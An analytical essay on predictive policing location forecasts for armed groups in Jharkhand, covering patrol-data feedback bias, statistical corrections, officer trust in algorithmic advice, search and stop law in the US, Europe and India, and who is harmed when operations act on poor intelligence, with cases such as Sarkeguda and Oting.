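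Patrols can raise or lower the recorded crime used in the next forecast, depending on the offence. When a patrol deters burglars, fewer burglaries are recorded and the next forecast is less likely to mark the place. But a patrol looking for traffic offences adds to the record, which makes the forecast more likely to mark the place again.

### When the group moves away

Both effects occur when police follow an armed group. More patrols in an area tend to lead to more clashes there, and so more sightings, but a group that learns where patrols go can avoid those areas.

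Suppose a group moves between two valleys. Over 100 days, police patrol valley A on 80 days and valley B on 20. A patrol in the same valley as the group has a 10% chance of meeting it. The expected number of encounters in a valley is the number of patrol days, times the share of time the group spends there, times 10%.

| Group's time in A | Group's time in B | Encounters in A | Encounters in B | A's share of encounters |
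|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 31% |

If the group ignores the patrols, the records make valley A look four times as likely as valley B, although the group spends equal time in each. If it avoids A and spends only 20% of its time there, its avoidance offsets the heavier patrolling of A, and the records show the valleys as equally likely, although the group is four times as likely to be in B. If it avoids A even more, the records correctly show B as more likely but still understate the difference.

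Nobody can tell from the Jharkhand records which effect was stronger, because the model's inputs do not include where police patrolled. Sriram and colleagues report that sightings were usually away from police camps. If patrols were most frequent near camps, the groups probably avoided those areas, because otherwise encounters should have clustered there. But Sriram and colleagues don't report how patrols were distributed.

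Sightings from attacks depend less on patrols, though they can also mislead. A group that ambushes police produces sightings where police go, and a group that burns road-building equipment may choose a road police seldom use.

If the map keeps counting old sightings for a long time, it adapts slowly when a group learns to change its movements. After the group abandons valley A, police may go on patrolling there for months because of the old sightings. Unlike burglars, the group also knows when and where police last saw it, so anyone who understood the expert map's rules could use the last three sightings to guess roughly where police would look next.

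The best measurements of this kind of adaptation come from poaching. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) used 138,000 GPS points from seven years of ranger patrols in Queen Elizabeth National Park, Uganda. More patrolling in an area reduced poaching there in the next period, while more patrolling on neighbouring land increased it, which suggests that some poachers moved from patrolled areas to nearby ones. An armed group can probably move faster than poachers who have to check snares, but nobody has published similar measurements for armed groups.

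The Uganda analysis depended on knowing how hard rangers had searched. *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) explains why by citing an earlier study in which rangers found less poaching after they cut their patrols in an area. The previous patrols might have deterred poachers, or the rangers might have missed more snares because they searched less.

### Recording where police looked

The simplest remedy is to log every patrol, including those that find nothing. A useful log gives the route, the time spent, the number of officers and what they found. *Wildlife laws monitoring as an adaptive management tool in protected area management* describes a basic version kept by rangers in Ghana's Kakum Conservation Area. Team leaders noted the starting point, departure time and members of each patrol. Managers then calculated signs of hunting per ranger per day and per kilometre, and discussed the reports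 every month.

An unsuccessful search is evidence too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a group is in a valley, and a search would find it 30% of the time if it were there. After a search finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) = 15%

If a more thorough search, with an 80% chance of finding the group if it were there, found nothing, the estimated probability that the group is in the area would fall to 5%. The Jharkhand model ignores failed searches, so its estimate would not change.

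Logging patrol routes takes officers' time, and an officer who wants to look busy can exaggerate a route unless a GPS device records it. If the log leaks, it would show an armed group where and when officers patrol. But without a log, Sriram and colleagues' hope that more frequent data will improve the model is optimistic, because more sightings from the same patrolled valleys could increase the model's confidence without making its map more accurate.

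### Weighting sightings by patrol effort

With a patrol log, an analyst can divide the encounters in each area by the patrol days spent there. In the two-valley example, this recovers the group's true division of time in every row of the table. If the group spends 20% of its time in valley A, the rates are 1.6 ÷ 80 = 0.02 encounters per patrol day in A and 1.6 ÷ 20 = 0.08 in B, a ratio of 20 to 80.

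Ensign and colleagues propose a version that doesn't change the forecasting software. If police visit area A 80% of the time and area B 20%, the analyst randomly discards 80% of the incidents that patrols discover in A and 20% of those in B. In the earlier example with five incidents a week, ten weeks of such patrols would discover 40 incidents in A and 10 in B, and about eight from each would remain. In their simulations, this kept PredPol's forecasts close to the correct rates, though the forecasts still fluctuated a good deal.

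Analysts can discard most of a city's data and still have enough left, but in Jharkhand police saw gang C only 20 times. Weighting keeps every sighting, but a sighting on land that police patrol one day in 100 would count 50 times as much as one on land they patrol every other day. If investigators had linked that sighting to the wrong group, the error would dominate the map. An analyst can cap the weights, but this brings back some of the original bias.

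Small numbers are a problem even when every record is correct. In the first row of the two-valley table, police expect one encounter in valley B over 100 days, and there is about a 37% chance that they will have none. The corrected map would then show the group as never there.

The correction should apply only to sightings that depend on patrols. Ensign and colleagues leave residents' reports unadjusted, and the equivalent in Jharkhand would be attacks that villagers or companies report. Police would therefore have to record how they learned of each sighting, information the Jharkhand formula does not include.

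The group may also move again once patrols change, and weighting doesn't predict that response because it only estimates where the group was under the old patrol routine. Even judging whether patrols deterred anyone is difficult. In *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2018) simulated poaching and patrols and tested a common method, which plots offences found per unit of patrol effort against the amount of effort. They found that it did not reliably reveal deterrence.

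### Keeping some patrols random

Weighting cannot correct for land that police never visit, because zero encounters in zero patrol days gives no estimate. So some patrols have to go outside the forecast areas. In the urn model, an officer who chose between the areas at random would eventually learn their true crime rates. Random patrols are also harder for an armed group to anticipate.

The previous section's rough figures for gang A can be used to estimate how many contacts police would lose by sending some patrols to random places. A patrol searching 10 square kilometres had about a 0.8% chance of covering the gang's location if it followed the forecast, and 0.2% if it went to a random place in the gang's known range. If one patrol in five went to a random place in that range, the average chance would fall to just under 0.7%. Over 1,000 patrols, police would make about seven contacts instead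 of eight.

That seems acceptable, but police would learn very little from contacts alone, because the 200 random patrols would cover the gang's location less than once on average. Officers would also need to count campsites and other traces, as in the blind searches described earlier. Random patrols can also take armed officers to places where they have no reason to be, unless the force chooses them from patrols it would consider making anyway.

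### Reports that do not need a patrol

A force can instead rely more on reports that don't come from patrols, such as a contractor's complaint of extortion or a villager's account of an attack. Using these reports weakens the loop, but the Bogotá results show that they are also biased. People may be least likely to report in the places where they most fear an armed group.

Police activity can also change how much people report. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of crime policy in Bolivia, makes reporting depend on trust in institutions and protection for witnesses, so records can rise while crime stays the same. If reports of a group increase after police open a camp in Jharkhand, the group may have moved closer, or villagers may feel safer talking to police.

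*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for such gaps in cities by comparing each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas and flagging unusual patterns for an audit. The method does not estimate how much crime is missing, and it would have little to compare if there were only a few dozen sightings spread over thousands of square kilometres. A survey of victims, like the one in Bogotá, would better show who does not report crimes, but answering it could be dangerous in a village that an armed group is watching.

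## What officers do with a forecast and what the law lets them do

A commander who sees a valley marked as a likely location can telephone the nearest camp, add a patrol or surround a village. These actions affect residents very differently, so they need different amounts of evidence.

### From alerting a camp to sending an armed party

How sure a commander should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a response brings a benefit B if the group is where the forecast puts it, and does harm C if it is not. If p is the probability that the group is there, the response is worthwhile only when

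p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (B + C)

If finding the group does 1,000 times as much good as a needless alert does harm, a probability of 0.1% is enough to justify alerting a camp. If searching the wrong family's home does a fifth as much harm as a successful search does good, the probability has to exceed 17% to justify a search. If attacking the wrong people is at least as bad as catching the right ones is good, the probability has to exceed 50% to justify an attack. These ratios are value judgements, and a commander who bears none of the harm may underestimate the harm of acting wrongly.

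The more intrusive responses also have narrower targets. A camp can prepare for a group that is anywhere nearby, but officers who search a house need to have the right house. The table uses the earlier figures for gang A.

| Response | What has to be true | Chance from the map alone | Evidence needed beyond the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerting a camp | The gang is in the likeliest 500 sq km | 40% | None |
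| Adding a patrol | The gang is in the 10 sq km the patrol covers | 0.8% | A reason to prefer this ground, unless police would patrol it anyway |
| Watching by drone | The gang is in the 10 sq km under the drone | 0.8% | A recent tip or fresh traces, and limits on filming homes |
| Stopping a person | This person belongs to the gang | 1 in 3,200 | Something about the person, such as a visible gun or a match to a warrant |
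| Searching a home | Gang members are in this home | 1 in 2,500 | Checked information about this home |
| Sending an armed party to make contact | The people at this spot are the gang | No figure | A recent identification by someone who saw them |

These chances are probably too high for days without a sighting. The figure for homes is also based on the assumptions that the 10 square kilometres contain 100 homes and that gang members, if present, are sleeping in five of them. If the gang camps in the forest, that chance is lower.

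An alert barely affects residents, but officers who receive one every day may stop reading them. A patrol puts armed officers on paths that villagers use, and it may run into the group by accident. A drone avoids both of the patrol's problems, and a flight over an empty clearing can give a commander reason to call off a search. But it films everyone below it, and officers may not be able to tell from the footage whether a line of people carrying loads and axes is the group or villagers collecting firewood.

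The later steps need evidence that the forecast has not already used. On a day with a fresh tip, the Jharkhand map already includes it. If the map marks a valley red and an informant has also named that valley, a commander who treats these as separate evidence is counting one report twice.

Patrols in Jharkhand already carry guns because the groups ambush police. The armed party in the last row is different because it sets out to make contact, which will probably lead to a gun battle. Before ordering that, a commander should also know who else is nearby and have a plan for accepting a surrender. Combing operations mix these kinds of action, because the same party stops people, searches homes and hopes to find the group. A commander who orders one based on the map has approved home searches on evidence that would justify only a patrol.

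### Ignoring forecasts, following them and rewriting them

Officers often ignore forecasts, as the police in Plainfield did. Field studies in Europe suggest that when officers do use forecasts, what they do with them depends heavily on how their force is organised.

Several German state forces have used Precobs, software that marks areas where another burglary is likely soon after a first. An operator at headquarters reviews each alert before patrols receive it. Dominik Gerstner (2018) evaluated a pilot in Baden-Württemberg and found at most a moderate effect on burglaries. Officers were divided about the method. Albert Meijer, Lukas Lorenz and Martijn Wessels (2021) compared Berlin with Amsterdam. In Berlin the forecasts strengthened control from above, which the researchers called an "algorithmic cage". Officers in Amsterdam had more room to use their own judgement and treated the system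 more like a colleague.

Someone may also change the forecast before it reaches a patrol. Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva followed a Dutch crime-forecasting system for 31 months. Intelligence officers had to explain its output to police managers but could not see how the system produced it. At first they passed the predictions on, then they began interpreting them, and eventually they substituted their own judgements, which managers could mistake for the algorithm's output. Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, found that the Dutch force's data specialists also exercise discretion. An auditor who interviews only patrol officers would miss these decisions.

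The clearest British figures come from facial recognition. It identifies faces rather than forecasting anything, but officers must make a similar decision about whether to stop a stranger because of a computer's output. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six London trials for a 2019 report and could assess 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as not credible, tried to stop the other 26 people and reached 22 of them. Their review removed many errors, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped were still the wrong person.

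### Trusting a computer that agrees

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) is the best-known experiment on this question with serving police. In an online survey, 124 Dutch officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, they chose between two places to go to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

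The researchers had interviewed other officers to learn which place they would choose from experience. Cash-machine robbers, for instance, usually flee by motorway in fast cars, so the place near the motorway matched professional judgement. The system randomly recommended either the matching place or the other one, with or without a short explanation. Some officers skipped scenarios, leaving 294 responses.

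| Average trust in the advice, from 1 to 7 | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matching professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgment, by about 0.4 points, while explanations made no statistically significant difference. Officers who trusted the advice more were also somewhat more likely to follow it, though that result was only just statistically significant.

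Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought. This overstates their results, since even contrary advice scored well above the midpoint of 4 on average. They also argue that officers are less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer against other evidence, than people in fields such as aviation. The experiment is weak evidence for that. The researchers excluded from the analysis a group of responses in which officers had received no advice, so the published results can't show how often the computer changed an officer's choice. Neither place was objectively right, so the results also can't show whether officers' trust helped them. Officers made their choices in an online survey, without the pressure of a real chase.

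Other experiments are consistent with this general pattern but not conclusive. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, found no automation bias in three studies. In one, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, but this did not happen among 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made officials more careful.

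Explaining predictions is a common remedy for misplaced trust, but it has worked poorly in predictive policing. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text explanations, visual explanations and a combination of the two on retired police officers and lay people. The combination increased the retired officers' trust in the predictions but did not improve their decisions.

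In Jharkhand, agreement between the map and an officer's instinct would be especially weak confirmation, because officers' own rules and tips shape the map.

### What an officer needs in order to refuse

A rule that a human must approve every operation protects nobody if the human always approves. The first thing a reviewer needs is time. A group's likely location may be out of date within a day, which creates pressure to decide quickly, but this is a better reason for a quick alert than for a quick home search. A force can set a shorter review for alerts and a longer one for home searches.

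The reviewer also needs information that the map leaves out: the age of the last sighting, the source of each tip, the result of the last search of the area and the number of people living there. An explanation of why the model marked a valley is a poor substitute, because the reviewer cannot use it to check whether the model is right. As a simple precaution, officers could write down where they would go before they see the forecast. This idea follows from the Dutch experiment, though nobody has tested it there. Agreement between an officer's choice and the forecast would then be some evidence that the forecast is right, at least if the officer's own tips are not already in the map.

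Someone with a good reason not to act on a forecast must have the authority to refuse or to choose a milder response. A junior officer who can only object to a superior doesn't have that authority.

Penalties can undo all of this by making officers afraid to cancel patrols. If a patrol has a 0.8% chance of covering the gang's location, an officer who cancels it will be right more than 99 times in 100. In the remaining cases, the gang may attack someone, and the cancellation will look negligent. An officer who approves every patrol avoids that risk, because patrols that find nobody are routine. Approving everything is therefore safer for an officer's career unless superiors judge refusals by what the officer knew at the time. Recording refusals helps only if officers do not expect the record to count against them.

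### Can a place make a person suspicious?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. To stop someone briefly, police usually need reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest that person is involved in a crime. To search a home, they normally need a warrant and probable cause, which is a higher standard than reasonable suspicion.

The leading case on places is *Illinois v. Wardlow*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2000. Several police cars drove into a part of Chicago known for heavy drug dealing. Sam Wardlow, who was holding an opaque bag, looked towards the officers and ran. They caught him, patted him down and found a handgun. The court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough by itself for reasonable suspicion, but that officers may consider it. Five of the nine justices decided that the area together with Wardlow's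 unprovoked flight was enough.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the other four, replied that innocent people run from police too, particularly where residents believe that contact with officers is dangerous. Given the earlier figure of one gang member for every 3,200 residents, someone who runs has a 3% chance of being a member if members are 100 times as likely as residents to run. If frightened residents run so often that members are only five times as likely to run, the chance is less than 0.2%. Courts do not use numerical thresholds for suspicion, but in both examples nearly all the evidence comes from the running and very little from the map.

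Offenders were presumably much more concentrated in Chicago's drug market than in a Jharkhand forest, so a judge should ask what a forecast's marking of a place means before calling that place a high-crime area. Plainfield's boxes for robbery and aggravated assault had a hit rate of 0.6%, and even those would be hard to describe as dangerous on that evidence alone.

A federal appeals court came closer to the question of forecasts in 2020, in *United States v. Curry*. Judge Floyd's majority opinion (2020) describes officers who arrived less than a minute after several shots were fired at or near an apartment complex. They found five to eight men walking calmly and separately behind it, away from where the officers thought the shots had come from. Johnson (2021) adds that the officers had no description of a suspect and approached only some of the men, asking them to raise their hands and show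 their waistbands. Billy Curry did not lift his shirt high enough, so an officer frisked him.

The court held nine to six that the emergency did not justify stopping Curry without suspicion, so prosecutors could not use the gun police found on him. The majority accepted that an emergency can sometimes justify such stops, for example when police seal off a clearly bounded area to find whoever committed a known crime. Judge Diaz, who agreed with the result, noted that police had used no roadblock, perimeter or other systematic method, according to The Federal Docket's *United States v. Billy Curry Jr*.

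Judge Wilkinson made the argument about forecasting in a dissent, writing that the majority had "delivered a gut-punch to predictive policing". He reasoned that sending officers in advance to places where crime is likely lets them respond faster, according to ABA Journal's *4th Circuit spars over predictive policing*. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Appeals Court Bashes Predictive Policing*, he also argued that states and cities, many with non-white majorities, should have some freedom to choose their own methods. Judge Thacker replied that predictive policing was "little more than racial profiling writ large". Fourth Circuit Federal Defender Offices (2020) summarise a second dissent, by Judge Richardson, as arguing that the officers had reacted reasonably to a developing emergency, which did not depend on forecasting.

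Wilkinson was right that a forecast can bring officers to a shooting sooner, and that residents of violent areas may want this. But the ruling concerns what officers may do to the people they find, and does not stop a police force from sending officers to the places its map identifies. The case also supports Thacker's general criticism less than it may seem to, because no court had examined a forecast's data or accuracy. The ruling binds federal courts in only five states, and six judges would have allowed the stop even though nothing singled Curry out before officers approached him.

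Under *Curry*, a stop based only on a movement forecast would be very hard to defend. The officers in that case knew that someone had fired a gun nearby within the past minute. Officers relying on a forecast know only that there is a small probability that a group is present, and they know of no crime that has just happened.

### How the US Border Patrol chooses drivers to stop

American police can often act on a prediction without having to persuade a court that it is grounds for suspicion. The Border Patrol, part of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), watches for drivers whose movements look unusual and asks local police to stop them for another reason. Tau and Burke (2025) describe the system in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press report based on court and government documents and interviews with people including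 eight former officials.

The process has four steps:

1. Cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, record number plates with the time and place. The agency has also drawn on cameras run by other agencies and private companies.
2. An algorithm flags vehicles because of where they came from, where they went and which route they took. A quick trip to the border region and back can be enough.
3. An agent reviews the flagged vehicle and may send a tip to local police.
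4. A local officer finds a traffic violation, stops the car, questions the driver and tries to search the vehicle.

Officers call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, because they hide the real reason for the stop. The Supreme Court allowed such stops in *Whren v. United States* (1996), which held that a real traffic violation justifies a stop whatever the officer's motive. Joel Babb, a Texas sheriff's deputy, testified that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". Officers can therefore stop a driver because an algorithm flagged them, and use a traffic violation as the legal reason. But under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), police cannot prolong a stop beyond its traffic purpose without reasonable suspicion of another crime.

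Police used pretext stops before they had predictive algorithms. Heydari (2024), in *Rethinking Federal Inducement of Pretext Stops*, shows that federal agencies have long trained local police to make these stops and given them incentives to do so.

In 2022 Babb stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man who had driven to Carrizo Springs, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from Mexico, and gone to a business meeting with a colleague. Deputies held him at the roadside for more than an hour and searched his car, but found nothing. In February 2025 a Texas officer stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a driver for a parcel company, for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Border Patrol had said his truck might contain contraband. The truck held none, but the officer arrested him for carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said was customers' payments. Prosecutors brought no charges,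 and the employer estimated his legal costs at $20,000.

Two failures do not show how often the system fails, and the available claims about its success conflict. One former agent told Tau and Burke that 85% of the stops in his California programme turned up contraband once he had learned to recognise suspicious patterns. A former official in another area knew of no seizure based on plate patterns alone. After searching Schott's car, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". All three are recollections or offhand remarks. The agency could resolve the conflict by publishing how many stops it requested and what police found.

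**Financial records.** In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams also analyse people's financial activity. The main example is Kyle Olson, whom a Montana highway patrol sergeant stopped in May. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that a Border Patrol analyst had seen "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" and looked up Olson's criminal history. The sergeant gave an obstructed number plate as the reason for the stop. Police charged Olson with driving under the influence and later, over marijuana found in his vehicle, with possession with intent to distribute.

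The search found drugs, so this case is not a simple false alarm. But we can learn as little about accuracy from one success as from Schott's case, especially as Olson's criminal history may have influenced the choice. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) infers that the government is collecting bank records in bulk and running them through an algorithm. The analyst's document, as quoted there, describes a review of sensitive databases, but this doesn't establish either point.

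CBP told the Associated Press that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and the Constitution. It added that the Border Patrol may legally operate anywhere in the United States. It would not tell 404 Media which financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, therefore asks in its October 2026 analysis, *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, whether the agency obtained financial records lawfully. Under a 1976 Supreme Court ruling, people have little constitutional protection for records held by their banks, so the lack of a warrant would not by itself show that the agency broke the law.

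The agency has legitimate reasons to keep some details secret, since smugglers who knew the exact criteria could avoid them. But it can keep its criteria secret and still tell a court that a prediction led to a stop. According to Tau and Burke, former officials said the agency had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing how it used its hidden cameras. Presenting a case that began with a concealed source as if it began with ordinary police work is called parallel construction, and it prevents a judge from asking how good the prediction was. Olson learned of the analyst's role only because prosecutors had to disclose documents in his criminal case. A driver whom police search and release would usually receive no such documents.

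Officers who make these stops also lack most of what they would need for a real review. They may learn from a tip in a group chat that a car made a short trip to the border, but not how many innocent drivers do the same. Babb testified only that federal agents watch travel patterns and "have a lot of toys".

On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County, which employed Babb, liable for the stop. According to Putman (2026), in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation had not happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. Without a real violation, the county could not rely on *Whren*. These grounds are narrower than Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) suggests; that press release, from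 Schott's lawyers, presents the verdict as a defeat for the whole scheme. A driver who really was speeding, as police said Gutierrez Lugo was, would have a much harder case, and the jury did not decide whether the Border Patrol may monitor drivers in this way. Senator Edward Markey had asked the agency to stop using the technology and explain its policies soon after the Associated Press report.

### Search zones in Europe

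Several European countries let police search anyone in a designated area without individual suspicion. These laws accommodate location forecasts more easily than American laws do, because the legal test is whether the place is dangerous enough.

In England and Wales, section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets a police inspector authorise searches for weapons in an area where the inspector reasonably believes serious violence may take place. An authorisation lasts up to 24 hours, and a superintendent can extend it by another 24. The UK Supreme Court upheld the power in 2015. In the Netherlands, a mayor can designate a security risk area, and a public prosecutor can then order searches there for up to 12 hours at a time.

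The European Court of Human Rights has accepted some search zones and rejected others. In *Gillan and Quinton v. United Kingdom* (2010), it ruled against a counter-terrorism power that let police search people without suspicion. London's police had continuously renewed an authorisation covering the entire city for years. The court found that the law gave officers too much discretion and had too few safeguards against arbitrary use. British police made just over 100,000 searches under the power in the year to March 2010 and arrested about 500 people, none of them for terrorism. Parliament replaced the power with a narrower one that requires reasonable suspicion that an act of terrorism will take place.

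In *Colon v. the Netherlands* (2012), the same court rejected a complaint from a man who had refused a search in central Amsterdam. The Dutch system split the decision between the mayor, who answers to an elected council, and the prosecutor. German courts have been stricter about police deciding on their own. In Hamburg, police could check people without suspicion in "danger zones". The city's higher administrative court considered these zones unconstitutional in 2015, partly because the law left too much of the choice of area to the police.

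A forecast could make a zone less arbitrary if it kept officers from choosing areas by prejudice. But it could also recreate the problem in *Gillan*. The Jharkhand map colours land by rank, so some area is always red, and a zone based on the map would never expire. A zone would need a minimum probability that the forecast has achieved in tests, an end date, and approval from someone outside the unit that made the map.

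### Searches and force under Indian law

Police in Jharkhand work mainly under ordinary criminal law. The Armed Forces (Special Powers) Act, which gives soldiers wider powers in parts of north-eastern India and in Jammu and Kashmir, does not apply there. The Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita (BNSS), which replaced the Code of Criminal Procedure in July 2024, contains the main rules on search and arrest.

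Section 185 of the BNSS lets police search without a warrant while investigating an offence. The officer must have reasonable grounds to believe that something needed for the investigation is in a particular place and that getting it any other way would take too long. Before the search, the officer must write down those grounds and, as far as possible, what the search is for. Police must record the search on video and send the written record to a magistrate within 48 hours. Section 44 lets police enter a place to arrest someone if they have reason to believe that the person is inside. Both sections require grounds that relate to a house or another specific place, but the map only gives a probability for a box of more than six square kilometres.

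The Communist Party of India (Maoist) is also a banned terrorist organisation, so the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act applies. Section 43A lets a designated officer authorise arrests and searches by day or night. The officer still needs reason to believe that the person has committed an offence or that the place contains evidence. That belief must be based on personal knowledge, written information from someone, or documents and other items. An informant's written report about a house could meet that test, but it's doubtful that a red box on a map could, since it contains no information about any particular house.

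These rules restrict police less than their wording suggests. Indian courts have long allowed prosecutors to use relevant evidence from an illegal search, so police there do not face the suppression of evidence that followed in *Curry*. Residents who object to a search usually have to complain afterwards, and the written grounds are then the main evidence of why officers came. If officers wrote only "credible input", a magistrate cannot tell whether they had a witness, a rumour or a forecast.

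The rules on force limit what a forecast can justify, though they do not mention forecasts. Under section 43 of the BNSS, officers may use all means necessary to arrest someone who resists, but the section gives them no right to kill anyone not accused of an offence punishable by death or life imprisonment. Many members of armed groups face such accusations, so this limit mainly protects other people, including nearly everyone a patrol would meet on land the forecast marks. Officers can separately claim self-defence if they reasonably fear death or serious injury.

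In *Om Prakash v. State of Jharkhand* (2012), India's Supreme Court said that police must arrest suspects and put them on trial, and may not kill them merely because they are dreaded criminals. An officer's claim of self-defence therefore depends on what the person does during the encounter, and running from a search party or carrying an axe through a forest marked red on the forecast map is not an attack.

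## Who bears the cost when the forecast is wrong

Commanders decide how to act on a location forecast, but a wrong forecast mostly harms people who had no part in that decision. Who is harmed depends on the type of error.

| Error | What happens | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Police search a place the group never used or has left | Residents, whom officers may stop, detain or shoot; officers, who may step on a mine or shoot each other |
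| Miss | The group is in a place the map left unmarked | Villagers, patrols and road builders near the group |
| Mistaken identity | Officers take other people for the group, at the marked place or on the way to it | Farmers, travellers, people at a gathering |
| Exposed tip | The group concludes from a search that someone informed on it | Anyone the group suspects, including people who told police nothing |

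One wrong forecast can cause several errors at once. If the map marks one valley while the group is in the next, police search the first valley's residents, and the officers who might have protected people in the second valley from the group are in the wrong place.

Marking more land reduces misses but exposes more people to false alarms. Doubling gang A's marked area from 500 to 1,000 square kilometres would have included 14 more of its 48 scored sightings. At the average population density of West Singhbhum district, the added land would also have contained 104,000 people.

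The Indian operations described below, in Chhattisgarh and Nagaland, show what armed parties have done with poor information about where a group was. They are relevant because a forecast can also supply poor information. As far as anyone knows, no algorithm played a part in these operations. Sriram and colleagues report no operational use of the Jharkhand model, so there is no basis for blaming it for any of the deaths.

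### Sarkeguda, 2012

On the night of 28 June 2012, about 200 members of the Central Reserve Police Force and the Chhattisgarh police set out for Silger, where intelligence had placed a group of Maoists. They did not reach Silger. Near Sarkeguda, 15 kilometres away, they came across villagers meeting in a clearing and opened fire, according to Frontline. Seventeen villagers died, seven of them under 18. P. Chidambaram, then home minister, announced that the dead included three important Maoist leaders.

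The security forces said that Maoists had fired first. A judicial commission led by V. K. Agarwal, a retired high court judge, rejected that account in 2019. Scroll.in's *Security forces indicted for killing 17 villagers, including seven minors, in Chhattisgarh* sets out the main findings:

- There was no convincing evidence that the people at the meeting were Maoists.
- The villagers had not fired. Six members of the security forces were wounded, probably by colleagues shooting in the dark.
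- Unexpected sounds may have caused some of the party to panic.
- The forces went on to beat villagers after the shooting, and killed one man, Irpa Ramesh, the next morning.
- Police documents showed "clear manipulation", so the commission dismissed the pellets that police said they had seized.

The commission reasoned that the villagers could not have been shooting, because the two officers in command had not fired back. That is weak evidence by itself, since commanders may be busy directing others. The wounds are better evidence. Some of the injured personnel had been hit on a toe or near an ankle, which the commission thought distant gunfire could not explain. Frontline reports that ten of the dead villagers had gunshot wounds in their backs, which suggests they were running away.

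Agarwal rejected part of the villagers' account, that they had met to plan a seed-sowing festival, and noted that some of them had "criminal antecedents". But a police record may contain only accusations. One of the dead, a schoolboy called Kaka Nagesh, had two police cases against him, the first from when he was 12.

The harm continued long after the shooting. Police arrested two of the wounded villagers in hospital, and a court acquitted them only in 2018, according to The Wire. One of them spent more than six years in jail, The Quint reports. The families' lawyers said the state had paid 200,000 rupees for each death and 20,000 for each injury. *Sarkeguda massacre* (Goyal, 2020) found that, a year after the commission's report, police had not opened a case against anyone involved in the shooting.

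The intelligence concerned Silger, and nobody appears to have told the party to expect Maoists at Sarkeguda. A force that counts false alarms only at the places its forecast marks would leave these deaths out, or might even count them as a success. The Jharkhand model treats a clash with police as a sighting, so a similar model using the security forces' account would have raised its later estimates of the probability of Maoists being around the three villages whose residents had died.

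Eleven months later, security forces made a similar mistake at Edesmetta, in the same district, when they fired on people gathered around a fire. Eight villagers died, and so did a commando whom his own colleagues may have shot, according to The Wire's *Eight Killed in Edesmetta Firing Were Neither Maoists Nor Armed*. Agarwal also led the inquiry into this shooting and again blamed panic. Scroll.in's *Chhattisgarh* quotes his finding that there was "no strong intelligence behind the operation". A forecast could hide that weakness, because its map always marks some area as the most likely, even when the intelligence is poor.

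### Oting, 2021

On the afternoon of 4 December 2021, soldiers at Oting, in the Mon district of Nagaland in north-east India, fired on a pick-up truck carrying eight men home from a coal mine. Six died and two survived with serious wounds. The soldiers, from an army special forces unit, had gone to the district after intelligence reported militants there. According to police investigators, their commander had learned that the militants were going elsewhere but did not tell his team.

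The Wire's *Army Officer Wilfully Suppressed Info That Could Have Prevented Nagaland Killings* gives the investigators' timeline, taken from a charge sheet of more than 300 pages:

- **3:30 pm.** An informant told a soldier that the militants planned to move towards Wapnyu, at least 10 kilometres from the ambush. The soldier passed this on and asked the commander to move the ambush.
- **3:50 pm.** The commander's technical team had tracked the phone of the militants' guide and confirmed the direction. He sent some of his soldiers the guide's photograph and told them to be alert, but left out where the guide was going.
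- **4:26 pm.** The soldiers opened fire on the truck.

No court has tested these allegations. The Armed Forces (Special Powers) Act requires the central government's permission to prosecute, and the government refused it. In *Rabina Ghale & Anr. versus Union of India & Ors* (2024), the Supreme Court of India therefore closed the case without examining the facts. Nagaland's challenge to the refusal was still pending in December 2026, according to The Morung Express' *Oting killings* (2026).

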